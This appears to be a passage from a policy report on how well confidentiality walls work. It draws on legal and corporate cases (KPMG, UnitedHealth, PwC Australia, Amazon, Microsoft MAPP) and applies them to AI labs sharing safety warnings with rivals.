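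The number of enforcement cases does not measure how many banks have leaky walls, because it also depends on the share that regulators catch. Five cases in a year among 100 banks could mean that five banks had leaky walls and regulators caught them all, or that fifty did and regulators caught one in ten.

The number of enforcement cases doesn't show how many leaks occurred. Working information barriers and undetected leaks produce no cases, while firms can face cases over weak barriers even when nothing leaked.

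Regulators are also more likely to notice some leaks than others. Someone judging German banks only by insider-trading prosecutions would have looked for leaks around very large price moves, but the German trading study found no sign of leaks there.

A rise in cases may mean only that regulators are investigating more. The SEC's run of cases since 2018, for instance, doesn't mean that information walls got worse that year. A fall could result from better walls, fewer investigators or a change in policy.

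Random inspections would give a better estimate. If inspectors chose 30 walls at random from a large group and found six to be seriously weak, the best estimate for the whole group would be 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 39%. Regulators would then know roughly how common weak walls are, but not how often secrets pass through them, because an inspector can find a shared password much more easily than evidence of a private conversation.

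## When do courts accept a wall?

Regulators usually examine a wall after something has gone wrong, but judges often have to decide in advance whether to trust one. This can happen when a client asks a court to stop its former advisers from helping an opponent, when a company objects to a rival's lawyers reading its secrets, or when a government sues to block a merger that would give one firm its competitors' data. Courts have rejected an elaborate wall in one such dispute and accepted a looser one in another, largely because the burden of proof differed.

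### KPMG's improvised wall

Prince Jefri Bolkiah, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, hired the accounting firm KPMG in 1996 to help with a lawsuit. About 170 KPMG staff worked for him over the next two years, and the firm learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it. In July 1998 the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had once chaired, asked KPMG to trace money that had left its funds. The investigation might lead to the prince, but KPMG took the job without telling him.

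In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, described a barrier that KPMG had put inside its forensic accounting department. The firm chose staff who had no confidential information about the prince. They worked mostly in Brunei, and in London they had their own file servers and a restricted room in a separate building. KPMG's lawyers held the papers from the earlier job, and the firm had deleted the electronic records. The lawyers interviewed everyone on the new team, and every member swore that they knew none of the prince's secrets. Another 146 people, who had worked for the prince, confirmed to the lawyers that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. The lawyers could not trace 23 others who had left the firm.

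KPMG's barrier was much stronger than Virtu's shared password, and nobody showed that information had leaked through it. The House of Lords still ordered KPMG to stop the work.

*Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, a case summary, quotes Lord Millett's test that a court should intervene "unless it is satisfied that there is no risk of disclosure". The risk has to be real rather than fanciful, but it doesn't have to be large. The former client only needs to show that the firm holds confidential information that may matter to the new job. The court then assumes that information moves around inside the firm unless the firm proves otherwise. Mondaq's *The great wall of China or the walls of Jericho* calls this a heavy burden. Reasonable precautions are not enough. KPMG had to show that its wall would work, whereas a bank can satisfy American securities law with policies that are "reasonably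 designed" to prevent misuse.

KPMG's precautions secured files and rooms well, but were less effective at stopping staff from sharing information. The forensic department had a little over 100 staff, who moved between projects and were used to working together. Lord Millett thought KPMG would find it very difficult to enforce confidentiality or prevent an unwitting slip in such a group. According to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999), he wanted a wall to be an established part of a firm's structure, not an ad hoc arrangement that depended on staff keeping a promise. But The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report* points out that he didn't rule walls out altogether.

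Lord Hope added that courts should be strict because the client may find it very hard to prove, after a leak, how the information got out and who received it, and because the firm is free to turn the second client away. An AI lab could also turn away a rival's warning, but its own models might then stay vulnerable.

Later courts have been less strict about improvised walls. In a 1999 case published by BAILII, a database of British judgments, investors in the Lloyd's insurance market were suing an accountancy firm, and the accountants helping them planned to merge with it. Mr Justice Laddie took Lord Millett to mean only that established walls are more likely to work. Laddie judged the barrier by whether it would work, regardless of when the firm had built it.

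A source lab might not benefit from the strict test, because it was never the recipient lab's client. The law firm Virtuoso had represented one company in a dispute with Glencairn that ended in a confidential settlement. Another Virtuoso team then acted for a second company, Final Touch, against Glencairn, which argued that the wall between the teams was inadequate. Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall* reports that Glencairn lost because a law firm doesn't owe a former opponent the same duties as a former client. Virtuoso therefore didn't have to prove that there was no risk. The judges in the Court of Appeal's *Glencairn v PS Inc* (2020) agreed that nobody could tell whether a disputed conversation between two attorneys had included confidential information, but that any such information had not reached Final Touch's team.

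A lab that sends a rival a warning is closer to Glencairn's position than to Prince Jefri's, because it has a right to confidentiality but the rival never worked for it. Unless their agreement said otherwise, an English court would probably expect the lab that sent the warning to prove the risk, even though the recipient holds most of the evidence.

### Lawyers who change firms

American lawyers run into a similar problem when they change jobs. The American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.10* (2023), which states adopt in their own versions, normally disqualifies a whole firm when one of its lawyers has a conflict of interest. If a lawyer who has been defending a drug company joins the firm that is suing it, the new firm would have to drop the case unless the drug company waived the conflict, which the rule allows.

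In 2009 the American Bar Association added an exception for conflicts that a lawyer brings from a previous firm. The new firm can keep the case if it promptly screens the newcomer from it and gives them no part of the fee. It must also describe the screen to the former client in writing and agree to answer questions about it. If the former client asks, the newcomer and a partner must certify at reasonable intervals that they are complying.

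The former client doesn't have to consent. But a court may still consider other factors and disqualify the firm, according to the official comments reproduced in the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.10*. According to the comments in the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), the written notice is meant to let the former client judge and criticise the screen. No public document gives a source lab that right under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

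States differ on the details. Massachusetts requires the firm and the newcomer to reasonably believe that the screen will be effective, which is harder to believe in a very small firm. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Mid engagement conflicts lateral hires firm mergers* (2020) adds that the ban on sharing the fee probably covers only pay tied directly to the case, not an ordinary salary or partnership share. An AI lab could similarly deny a screened researcher a bonus for a particular product, but it could hardly stop the researcher's company shares from rising if that product did well.

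New York was slower to accept screens. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Attorney Professional Forum*, the state recently amended its rule to allow them for some lawyers who change firms, partly because lawyers now move so often. The firm must set up the screen as soon as reasonably possible after it discovers the conflict.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether screens work. For *Tangled Loyalties* (2002), the sociologist Susan Shapiro interviewed lawyers at 128 Illinois firms about how they handle conflicts of interest. Interviews can show how firms run their screens, but not how often secrets get through them. Counting complaints wouldn't show this either, because a former client rarely finds out that its old lawyer has talked. Researchers could detect leaks in German banks because they could measure the results of thousands of trades. Lawsuits are fewer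 and more varied, and a firm's shrewd argument may come from its lawyers' skill rather than a leak.

### Rivals' secrets in a lawsuit

Lawsuits between competitors are closer to the AI labs' situation, because each side has to hand over documents that the other could use in its business. Judges handle this with protective orders, which limit who may read the documents and what readers may do with them. The hard cases often involve a company's own lawyers, who may need the documents to run the lawsuit but also work alongside the people who set prices.

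In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), a dispute about steel imports, an appeals court held that a trade court should not have refused a company's lawyers access to confidential information just because they were employees. An outside lawyer can be just as close to a client's business, so a judge should look at what each lawyer actually does. The risk comes from "competitive decision-making", which means advising on or taking part in choices, such as pricing or product design, that the client makes in light of similar information about a competitor. A judge might therefore give access to an employee who only handles lawsuits but refuse it to an outside lawyer who advises on prices. In an AI lab, a judge would ask whether someone with the title "safety researcher" also helps decide what the lab builds or when it releases a model.

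In *FTC v. Exxon* (1980), another appeals court had already upheld limits on Exxon's own lawyers' access to confidential information from Reliance Electric, which Exxon was buying. The judges wrote that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned", however good a person's intentions. The experiments on jurors and judges partly support this.

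*In re Deutsche Bank* (2010) extended this worry to patent applications. A company called Island was suing the bank over patents, and Island's main trial lawyer would read the bank's confidential documents. The bank feared that the same lawyer would also work on Island's new patent applications. Applicants can reword their claims while the patent office considers them, so a lawyer who knew what a rival planned to sell could word a claim to cover it, perhaps without realising where the idea came from.

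The bank wanted a prosecution bar, an order that lets a lawyer read the documents but keeps that lawyer away from related patent applications. The appeals court ruled that the information that triggers the bar, the work it prohibits, the subjects it covers and how long it lasts must all match the risk. Financial data would not normally justify a bar because it is little use in writing a patent, but unreleased technology might. A lawyer who only does the paperwork for applications could be exempt, but one who shapes their content usually could not. To be exempt, even a lawyer with a low-risk role must show that losing the lawyer's help would harm the client more than an accidental use of the other side's secrets would harm the other side. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to apply these rules.

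A prosecution bar is one of the few legal tools aimed at uses of confidential information that nobody could later prove. A lawyer can comply without forgetting anything, and the bar has an end date. In the model order of the federal court for Northern California, which hears many technology cases, it lasts until two years after the lawsuit ends. Two years would be a very long time in AI research. A judge can also punish a lawyer who breaks a protective order, and the lawyer may lose the right to practise, a penalty AI researchers don't face because they don't need a licence.

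### UnitedHealth's firewall

Courts also judge walls inside a single company that holds its rivals' data. UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest commercial health insurer in the United States, and Optum, which sells services to nearly all the other insurers. In January 2021 UnitedHealth agreed to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion and combine it with part of Optum. Change ran the country's largest clearinghouse for medical claims, a network that carries bills and payment information between doctors and insurers.

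The US government sued to stop the purchase. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) argued that Change's data revealed how rival insurers designed their plans and calculated payments to doctors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022) breaks the government's argument into steps. Optum would gain access to the rivals' claims data and the right to use it. It would have a reason to pass the data, or insights from it, to UnitedHealthcare. Rivals would expect this and put less effort into new ideas that UnitedHealthcare could copy, and competition would suffer. The government had to show that each step was likely.

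Judge Carl Nichols assumed that the government had established the first step. Just over half of all commercial medical claims passed through Change's clearinghouse, and Change had the right to reuse the data from about half of those, or roughly a quarter of the total. For many of UnitedHealthcare's main competitors, the share it could reuse was between 12% and 21%.

But Optum already received similar information from rival insurers, and Nichols treated its past behaviour as evidence of what it would do. Optum could have started using rivals' secrets to help UnitedHealthcare years earlier, but he found no evidence that it had.

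Much of that finding rested on what executives said they knew. Asked whether any UnitedHealthcare employee had broken the firewall policies by accessing the data of Optum's outside customers, UnitedHealth's chief privacy officer answered, "Not that I'm aware of." Such an answer can be honest and still wrong, like the assurances Morgan Stanley's staff gave to sellers. The government was partly to blame for the lack of better evidence, because its expert had not examined the claims data Optum already held.

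Nichols also found that UnitedHealth had more to lose than to gain by misusing the data. Optum had about $63 billion a year in revenue from outside customers, and three of the five largest customers of the division that would absorb Change were among UnitedHealthcare's main competitors. The government's economist, Gautam Gowrisankaran, replied that misuse would cost UnitedHealth very little because customers would never find out. Nichols dismissed this as speculation. He had a point, because the risk of losing customers could deter misuse even if detection was unlikely. A 1% chance of losing all that business would be an expected loss of $630 million in revenue. But this assumes that every customer would leave, and a firm can make detection less likely by not looking for leaks.

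UnitedHealth had prohibited its businesses from sharing such information since 2007. In May 2022, three months after the government sued, it issued a more detailed firewall policy for the Change deal. Lord Millett might have been suspicious of that timing, but Nichols accepted that the new policy formalized existing practice. Optum's contracts also required it to protect customers' data and typically let insurers audit its protections. The government objected that UnitedHealth could later repeal the policy, which Nichols thought possible but unlikely.

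The theory also failed because no rival supported it. The rivals trusted the firewall, whether or not it deserved their trust. Employees of Cigna, Aetna and Anthem all testified that the merger would not make their companies innovate less. One competitor had said it was "highly confident and convinced" that Optum would not share its information.

KPMG would probably have won under the rules that applied to UnitedHealth. If a judge thought there was a 20% chance that a secret would cross a wall, the wall would fail Lord Millett's test, but the government would be far from proving that misuse was likely. The government appealed the UnitedHealth ruling, and Rooney, Powell and colleagues hoped in *DOJ Appeals Loss to UHG/Change* (2022) for a clearer statement of the law, but the government dropped the appeal in 2023.

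### What has come out since the ruling

Investors sued UnitedHealth in May 2024 over its assurances about "robust firewall processes", according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Two institutional shareholders made a broader case against its executives and directors in August 2026. The allegations in their *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (Cohen Milstein, 2026) contradict much of the testimony that Nichols believed.

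The shareholders allege that Optum's business systems had no technical firewall when the judge ruled. One database held all of Optum's commercial contracts, including prices, and they say it did not restrict access by job role until January 2024, 16 months after the decision. In March 2022 an employee allegedly called the company's protocols "worthless" in a chat, because people who asked for data only had to sign a promise not to look at things they shouldn't. Other employees had discussed an incident in which UnitedHealthcare staff opened competitors' data and copied it into their own case-tracking system.

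Labels that were supposed to hide Optum's customer data from UnitedHealthcare employees were also allegedly missing from certain records across more than 100 systems. A user reported the problem in September 2023, and Optum took until October 2024 to fix it.

These allegations are unproven, and some are less damaging than they sound. Several of the listed systems exposed customers' data to other parts of Optum, not to a rival insurer. Copying data into a case-tracking system breaks a wall, but the person who copied it may not have used it to compete. The court had also already heard some of this. The government had told Nichols that UnitedHealth's data controls showed "repeated failures" and had cited logs of UnitedHealthcare employees receiving access to outside customers' sensitive data, but he found the executives more convincing.

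Many of the details also come from the investors' suit, which the Californian public pension fund CalPERS now leads. Claims Journal's *Judge Rules UnitedHealth Must Face Shareholder Suit by CalPERS* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a judge dismissed the claims about 43 of the 48 statements that CalPERS had called misleading. The surviving claims concern deals that raised UnitedHealth's 2024 earnings. UnitedHealth calls the case baseless. The dismissal is weak evidence that the firewalls existed, because a securities claim can fail for many other reasons, such as a lack of evidence that executives meant to deceive anyone.

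If the allegations are true, Nichols was wrong about the wall, but he may still have been right about the merger, because nobody has shown that UnitedHealthcare used rivals' data to win business.

### Clean teams in mergers

Companies that plan to merge need to study each other's costs, customers and prices before the deal closes, but the law treats them as competitors until then. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Insilco, which had obtained a rival's customer-by-customer prices before buying the rival. If the deal had collapsed, Insilco would have gone back to competing with a company whose prices it knew.

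Merging companies often solve this with a clean team, a small group that may see the other side's data and stays out of commercial decisions. Its members are usually outside consultants and lawyers, sometimes with employees who have no role in pricing, sales or product plans. Suppose two chip makers want to know how much they would save by combining their purchasing. The clean team compares their contracts and reports that the merged company would save about $40 million a year. Before executives see the report, lawyers check that nobody could work out a supplier's price from it. If the deal falls through, the team returns or destroys the data, and the clean team agreement may keep employees who served on the team out of competing roles for some months.

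In *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth Group* (2011), a drug supplier accused UnitedHealth and another insurer of colluding on prices before they merged. An appeals court ruled for the insurers, partly because they had exchanged mostly general or averaged figures and their lawyers had controlled the more sensitive material.

Clean teams suit mergers because executives need only the team's conclusions, and because the arrangement soon ends. If the deal closes, one company owns all the secrets and no longer needs the wall. Rival AI labs would need a wall for as long as they shared safety information. Their engineers also need more than conclusions, because they can't use a summary to block a jailbreak if it leaves out how the jailbreak works.

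### What persuades a judge

Judges are most willing to accept separation when it starts before anyone has read the secret. KPMG had to build its wall around people who already knew the prince's affairs, whereas a clean team starts with people who have no commercial role. Judges also care more about what a reader works on than about their employer or title, and prefer restrictions that fit the secret. Barring everyone who had seen a jailbreak from all product work would go well beyond what *Deutsche Bank* requires, but a lab could much more easily defend barring someone who had read an unreleased training method from related research.

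It also matters what the outsider can do if it distrusts the wall. Under Model Rule 1.10, a former client gets a description of the screen and can challenge it in court. Optum's customers could audit its firewall and take their business elsewhere. A source lab could stop sending warnings, but that is a much smaller threat than the $63 billion in revenue Optum stood to lose, and the source lab would be less protected itself if its rivals stopped sending warnings in return.

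A judge who accepts a wall that meets all these conditions is still only predicting that it will work. KPMG's staff swore that they knew nothing, and UnitedHealth's executives swore that they would never misuse the data, but neither court could test whether information actually crossed the wall. Courts also rarely check afterwards. Nichols ordered UnitedHealth to sell one of Change's products but left the firewall as company policy, so the court had no role in finding out whether it worked. The certificates under Model Rule 1.10 are the nearest thing to a later check, but they come from the screened lawyer and a partner, whose firm could lose the case if either of them admitted to a leak.

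## What happened when firms were trusted with outsiders' secrets?

The judge in the UnitedHealth case trusted the company partly because it had more to lose than to gain by misusing its rivals' data. PwC Australia, part of one of the world's four largest accounting networks, had a similar reason to keep secrets when the government consulted one of the firm's partners on confidential plans for new tax laws. The partner passed the plans to colleagues, who used them to win clients. The public learned of this only in January 2023, more than nine years after he first promised to keep the plans secret.

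### Three signed promises

Peter Collins led PwC Australia's international tax practice, which advised multinational companies. Australia's Treasury wanted his views on laws to stop such companies from avoiding tax. He signed confidentiality agreements on 11 December 2013, in April 2016 and in February 2018. They barred him from sharing what he learned without the Treasury's approval.

He shared it anyway with colleagues in Australia and overseas, and some of them told clients or potential clients. According to the Australian Senate's *PwC* (2023), a committee report on the affair, the firm earned at least A$2.5 million from its first round of work helping clients sidestep the main law, which took effect in January 2016. The scheme put about A$180 million of tax a year at risk.

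PwC later gave the committee a list of 63 current and former partners and staff who had received at least one email containing confidential information about the law. It argued that many of them might have done nothing wrong, because the email went to two large distribution lists and nothing in it showed that the information was confidential. If so, Collins's signature gave the Treasury no protection against most of the people who received its plans.

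The A$2.5 million was less than a tenth of one percent of PwC Australia's revenue for the 2023 financial year, which was A$3.4 billion according to an independent review the firm published. It would have made no sense for the firm as a whole to risk its government work for that. But the people who misused the plans were trying to win clients for their own practice, and the risk to the firm's reputation evidently didn't stop them. The same could happen in an AI lab. The lab might lose a great deal if a rival caught it exploiting a warning, while a team with a launch deadline would mostly see the benefit.

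Like the McKinsey partners who oversaw MIO's investments, Collins had two jobs that gave him a conflict of interest. The Treasury presumably valued his advice because his work for multinationals had taught him how they arranged their taxes. An AI lab may likewise struggle to find people who understand a rival's warning but don't work on the lab's own products.

The tax office was the first to notice a problem. By April 2016 it could see companies trying to avoid a law that was only months old, and later that year it demanded documents from the four big accounting firms. PwC withheld many of them by claiming legal professional privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Tax officials found hints of the breach in emails at the end of 2017, but secrecy rules barred them from giving the Treasury details. Collins signed his third agreement with the Treasury in February 2018.

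Federal police looked at selected documents for about a year, and they and the tax office concluded that there was too little evidence for a formal investigation. The tax office then took until July 2020 to refer Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which licenses tax advisers. The board published its findings around the end of 2022. It cancelled Collins's registration, barred him from reapplying for two years, and ordered PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest and report on its progress twice a year.

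The consequences became much more serious in May 2023, after another Senate committee published 144 pages of PwC's emails. The chief executive, Tom Seymour, stood down, PwC put nine partners on leave, and the Treasury asked the police to consider a criminal investigation. In September 2025 the Tax Practitioners Board (2025) cancelled Seymour's registration too and barred him from reapplying for four years. It found he had received notice that people reporting to him, including Collins, would take part in confidential consultations. Ravlic (2025) reports that the board finished the last of its nine cases a month later.

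The board found that Collins disclosed the plans and that PwC lacked adequate arrangements to manage conflicts of interest. PwC's acting chief executive admitted this in an open letter. The Australian Senate committee concluded that PwC had deliberately covered up the breach for years. It's still unclear how many of the 63 recipients knew what they were reading.

### Hiring people who knew

KPMG's American firm, a separate partnership from the British one in the Prince Jefri case, misused secrets that nobody had entrusted to it. It got them by hiring people who knew them.

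The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audits of companies listed in the United States. It keeps secret which audits it will inspect until it notifies the accounting firm, so the firm can't give those files extra preparation. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, and KPMG made improving its inspection results a priority.

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how KPMG obtained its regulator's confidential inspection plans, and KPMG admitted the facts in it. In the spring of 2015, the firm recruited Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. His new colleagues asked about the plans over lunch on his first day. Sweet testified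 that David Middendorf, who ran the firm's audit quality group, told him the next day to remember who paid him. Sweet handed over the list within about a week.

Sweet then pressed KPMG to hire a friend, Cynthia Holder, who sent him confidential material while she was still at the PCAOB. After she joined KPMG, her former colleague Jeffrey Wada became the source. In March 2016, soon after missing out on a promotion, Wada phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. He was working on inspections of a different accounting firm by then but could still get KPMG's list, which suggests that the PCAOB let more of its staff see it than needed to.

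The 2015 list had arrived too late to be of much use, because KPMG had already locked nearly all the audit files. The 2016 list arrived within the 45 days auditors had to complete their files after issuing a report. KPMG staff went back over the files of seven banks and suggested changes, and a partner told the audit teams that this was part of a routine programme.

PCAOB inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' estimates of their loan losses, but in 2016 they had no such criticism and picked out two of the bank audits as examples of high quality. When the PCAOB learned of the scheme, it inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found problems with loan losses in six. If each of the seven audits KPMG had prepared using the stolen information had also had a 60% chance of failing, the chance of all seven passing would have been about 1 in 600. This is only a rough measure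 of how much the information helped, because ten audits is a small sample and the inspectors may have been stricter the second time.

AI labs could misuse shared safety tests in a similar way. If a lab trained its model on the exact prompts in the Frontier Model Forum's shared test datasets, the model would look safer than it was.

To help a KPMG partner win the audit of a Spanish bank, Sweet also sent the partner the PCAOB's confidential comments on what another firm had done wrong when auditing a different Spanish bank. A lab that shares a jailbreak report might similarly fear that a rival's sales team would use it to win customers.

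In February 2017 Wada supplied a list of 47 audits due for inspection in the coming year. Middendorf called it "too good not to use". Sweet's superior told him to be careful about how he warned the partners in charge of those audits, but one partner suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information. Her concerns reached the firm's senior management. The PCAOB learned of the scheme when they reported it, about 21 months after it began.

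KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicitly using PCAOB data and for widespread cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) fined the firm's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

The criminal cases eventually failed. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) explains that the wire fraud charges depended on the stolen information being "property", and an appeals court had decided in 2022 that a regulator's confidential information was not. A judge cancelled Holder's convictions after she had served eight months in prison. Sweet and two other colleagues who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions cancelled, and the government dropped its cases against Middendorf and Wada.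 These outcomes don't change the facts that KPMG admitted. Someone who took a rival lab's results could also still be punished, because American law separately protects companies' trade secrets.

An information barrier around a recipient lab's safety team would not have stopped any of this. A new employee can bring in a rival's secrets without declaring them, and the manager who should object may be the one asking for them. A neutral custodian holding the labs' warnings would face the same risk whenever a lab hired one of the custodian's staff.

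### Software that used sellers' data

Amazon's case is less like safety sharing, because independent sellers gave the company their data so they could sell on its website, not to protect anyone. But it shows how secrets can affect commercial decisions without anyone repeating them.

Amazon runs a marketplace for outside sellers and also competes with them as a retailer. The European Commission's *Cases AT.40462* (2022) describes an internal policy that let employees see and use confidential seller information only if they needed it for their jobs. But every employee in the retail and marketplace businesses could technically open the central system that held individual sellers' data. Amazon didn't show sellers the policy, and its contract with them didn't limit how it could use records of their sales.

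Software made most of Amazon's retail decisions, including which products to stock, what to charge and how much to order, and sellers' unpublished data fed directly into it. A rule about what employees may read does not restrict such software. Similarly, if an AI lab let its internal assistants search a folder of rivals' warnings, a product manager could benefit from those warnings without opening the folder.

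The software typically worked with totals instead of individual sellers' figures, but if one seller accounts for 95 of the 100 units sold of a product, the total shows almost exactly how that seller is doing. The European Commission found that Amazon could calculate totals for a single product, and that Amazon had described combined seller data as commercially sensitive in one of its own policy documents.

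It is less clear how often employees misused the data. According to a Politico report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Knew Seller Data Was Used To Boost Company Sales*, auditors in a 2015 internal audit warned senior leaders that 4,700 people working on Amazon's own sales had unauthorised access to sellers' data. The auditors identified one case in which an employee had used that access. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told Congress in 2020 he couldn't guarantee that nobody had ever broken the policy.

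According to a chronology by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats, former employees said that staff who developed Amazon's own brands regularly used individual sellers' data. Amazon replied that, in two cases reported by the Wall Street Journal, a single former employee had looked only at combined data, as its policy allowed. Amazon's *Response to House Judiciary Committee letter on seller data* also argues that using store data is normal in retail, and that the company adopted its policy voluntarily to reassure sellers.

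The European Commission opened its investigation in July 2019, four years after the internal audit. Its findings against Amazon remained preliminary, and Amazon disagreed with them. The two sides settled in December 2022 with legally binding commitments. Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data to benefit its retail business. The promise covers automated tools as well as employees, according to TechHQ's *Amazon and EU Commission reach agreement over two antitrust probes*.

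Amazon's commitment limits what it may use the data for, and this limit can be enforced. According to EUbusiness, the commitment lasts five years and an independent trustee monitors it. If Amazon breaks it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover without having to prove a breach of competition law.

### Microsoft's early warnings

The closest match to the AI labs' exchange is the Microsoft Active Protections Program, in which Microsoft tells security firms about flaws in its own products. Some of these firms sell products that compete with Microsoft's. Members receive the details shortly before Microsoft's monthly security update, so they can protect their customers before attackers learn of the flaws. Every member signs a non-disclosure agreement.

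In 2012, Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) that one member, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken that agreement and been expelled. Code that could help attackers exploit a flaw had appeared in public that year. SecurityWeek reports that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which pointed to a leak from the programme.

Later leaks have been suspected but not confirmed. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking information that led to a worldwide hacking campaign. In 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had tipped them off. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that the company would not disclose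 its findings and spoke of "multiple working theories". A researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest that May, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, so the hackers may have learned of it without a leak from a member.

Microsoft restricted access without publicly establishing that anyone had leaked. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws they discover to the government within 48 hours. A member that intended to keep Microsoft's secrets could therefore still come under state pressure to pass them on. Microsoft stopped giving firms in countries with such laws any code that demonstrates a flaw. It first planned to send them only a general description, along with the fix, but its current rules give them that information six hours before the update. Other members get at least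 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones get five days.

These limits work even if a member has no wall, because it can't leak demonstration code that Microsoft never sent it. But the customers of restricted firms may get protection later. A source lab could also send less detail to recipients it trusted less, but engineers given a vague description of a jailbreak might not be able to block it. The lab would at least need to know about any legal duty a recipient had to pass the information on, which Microsoft makes applicants disclose. That precaution will matter more to AI labs if the Frontier Model Forum extends its exchange to developers in more countries.

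Microsoft also checks whether members use the information as intended. Members must build protections themselves and may not make or sell tools for attacking networks. Ten days after each update, they report how useful the information was. After 30 days, they list the flaws they have covered and provide data on how their protections are performing. A member could file perfect reports and still misuse the information, but Microsoft would notice if a member took its warnings and did nothing for customers. The Forum has not said whether its members must file similar reports.

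#### How reassuring is the record?

Microsoft started its vulnerability-sharing programme in 2008, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*. It has since given dozens of firms advance notice of roughly 200 monthly updates, and one breach by a member has been publicly confirmed. This is evidence that competitors can share sensitive information for years without the arrangement collapsing, even if some leaks were never traced.

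But Microsoft's warnings are unusually easy to share safely. Most of their value to an attacker is in the hours or days before the fix comes out, and attacks may reveal a serious leak. Members also profit from using the warnings as Microsoft intends, because a security firm that protects its customers sooner has a better product. Jailbreak reports are similar in these respects, but unpublished capability results aren't, mainly because their most profitable use has nothing to do with safety.

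The AI labs' own exchange has no publicly known abuse either, but it is only 20 months old. Twenty months after Collins signed his first agreement, the tax office had not yet found any sign of a breach. KPMG's scheme took about 21 months to come to light.

### Promises, purposes and access

| Case | Promise of secrecy | Limit on use | Limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Collins signed three agreements | The firm had no adequate controls on conflicts of interest | Emails went to large distribution lists |
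| KPMG | The PCAOB's staff had to protect its information | KPMG had no right to use the lists at all | An inspector assigned to another firm could get KPMG's list |
| Amazon | An internal policy that sellers never saw | None in the sellers' contract; binding since 2022 | Need-to-know on paper, open in practice |
| Microsoft | Every member firm signs an agreement | Members must build protections and report back | Less trusted members get less detail and less notice |

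The confidentiality agreements did not prevent either breach, but they gave the Australian regulator clear grounds for punishing Collins, and gave Microsoft clear grounds for expelling DPTech. It also mattered who had signed. Microsoft could hold a whole company responsible, but the Treasury's agreements bound only Collins, so the regulator had to rely on PwC's separate duties as a tax agent to discipline the firm.

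Access limits, which restrict who can see information, and purpose limits, which restrict what people can use it for, fail in different ways. Amazon's access limit failed because nobody had built it into the computer system. A purpose limit applies to people who already have the information, so someone must be able to see what they do with it. For example, Microsoft can count the protections its members produce, and Amazon's trustee can check what data the retail software uses.

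In each of the three proved leaks, somebody noticed a side effect. Tax officials saw companies avoiding a new law suspiciously fast, a KPMG partner received a warning that suggested inside knowledge, and code from Microsoft's programme turned up in public. If an AI lab used a rival's capability result to choose its next project, there might be no such side effect. The person most likely to notice would be a colleague, as at KPMG, where one partner's suspicion ended the scheme. But the Australian Senate committee found no evidence that any colleague or leader at PwC had objected before the affair became public.

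## What would antitrust law require of a recipient lab?

No American law yet requires an AI lab to keep a rival's safety information away from its product and research teams. Antitrust law still gives the lab a reason to do so, because an exchange is more likely to be illegal if the information reaches people who set prices or release dates. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would add a stronger reason. It would shield labs from antitrust claims when they share safety information, but a recipient would qualify only if it had "reasonable internal controls" on how its staff could use the information.

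### How could sharing a warning be illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A lab that decides on its own to delay a model has made no agreement, so it doesn't violate section 1. Felstead explains that some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their actual effects. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

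A court would probably judge an exchange of safety information under the rule of reason. Suppose Lab A plans to cut its subscription price from $30 a month to $20 in March because it expects Lab B to release a better model then. A learns from B's safety report that the model has failed a test and won't be ready until June. If A postpones the cut for three months, its five million subscribers pay $150 million more than they would have. The labs never discussed prices, but their agreement to exchange information has weakened competition, and the subscribers could sue. Under the rule of reason, the court would weigh the extra cost against any benefit from the exchange, such as better safeguards on A's model. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases, and winners can collect three times their losses, or $450 million here.

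The source lab mainly fears that A will use the report to compete harder, which is almost the opposite of the antitrust concern. Antitrust law generally allows that, unless the copying discourages labs from developing new ideas, as the government argued in the UnitedHealth case. An information barrier could prevent both problems, since A's pricing team can't respond to a delay it doesn't know about. But a lab that built its barrier only to satisfy an antitrust court might guard release dates carefully and leave its rivals' research ideas unprotected.

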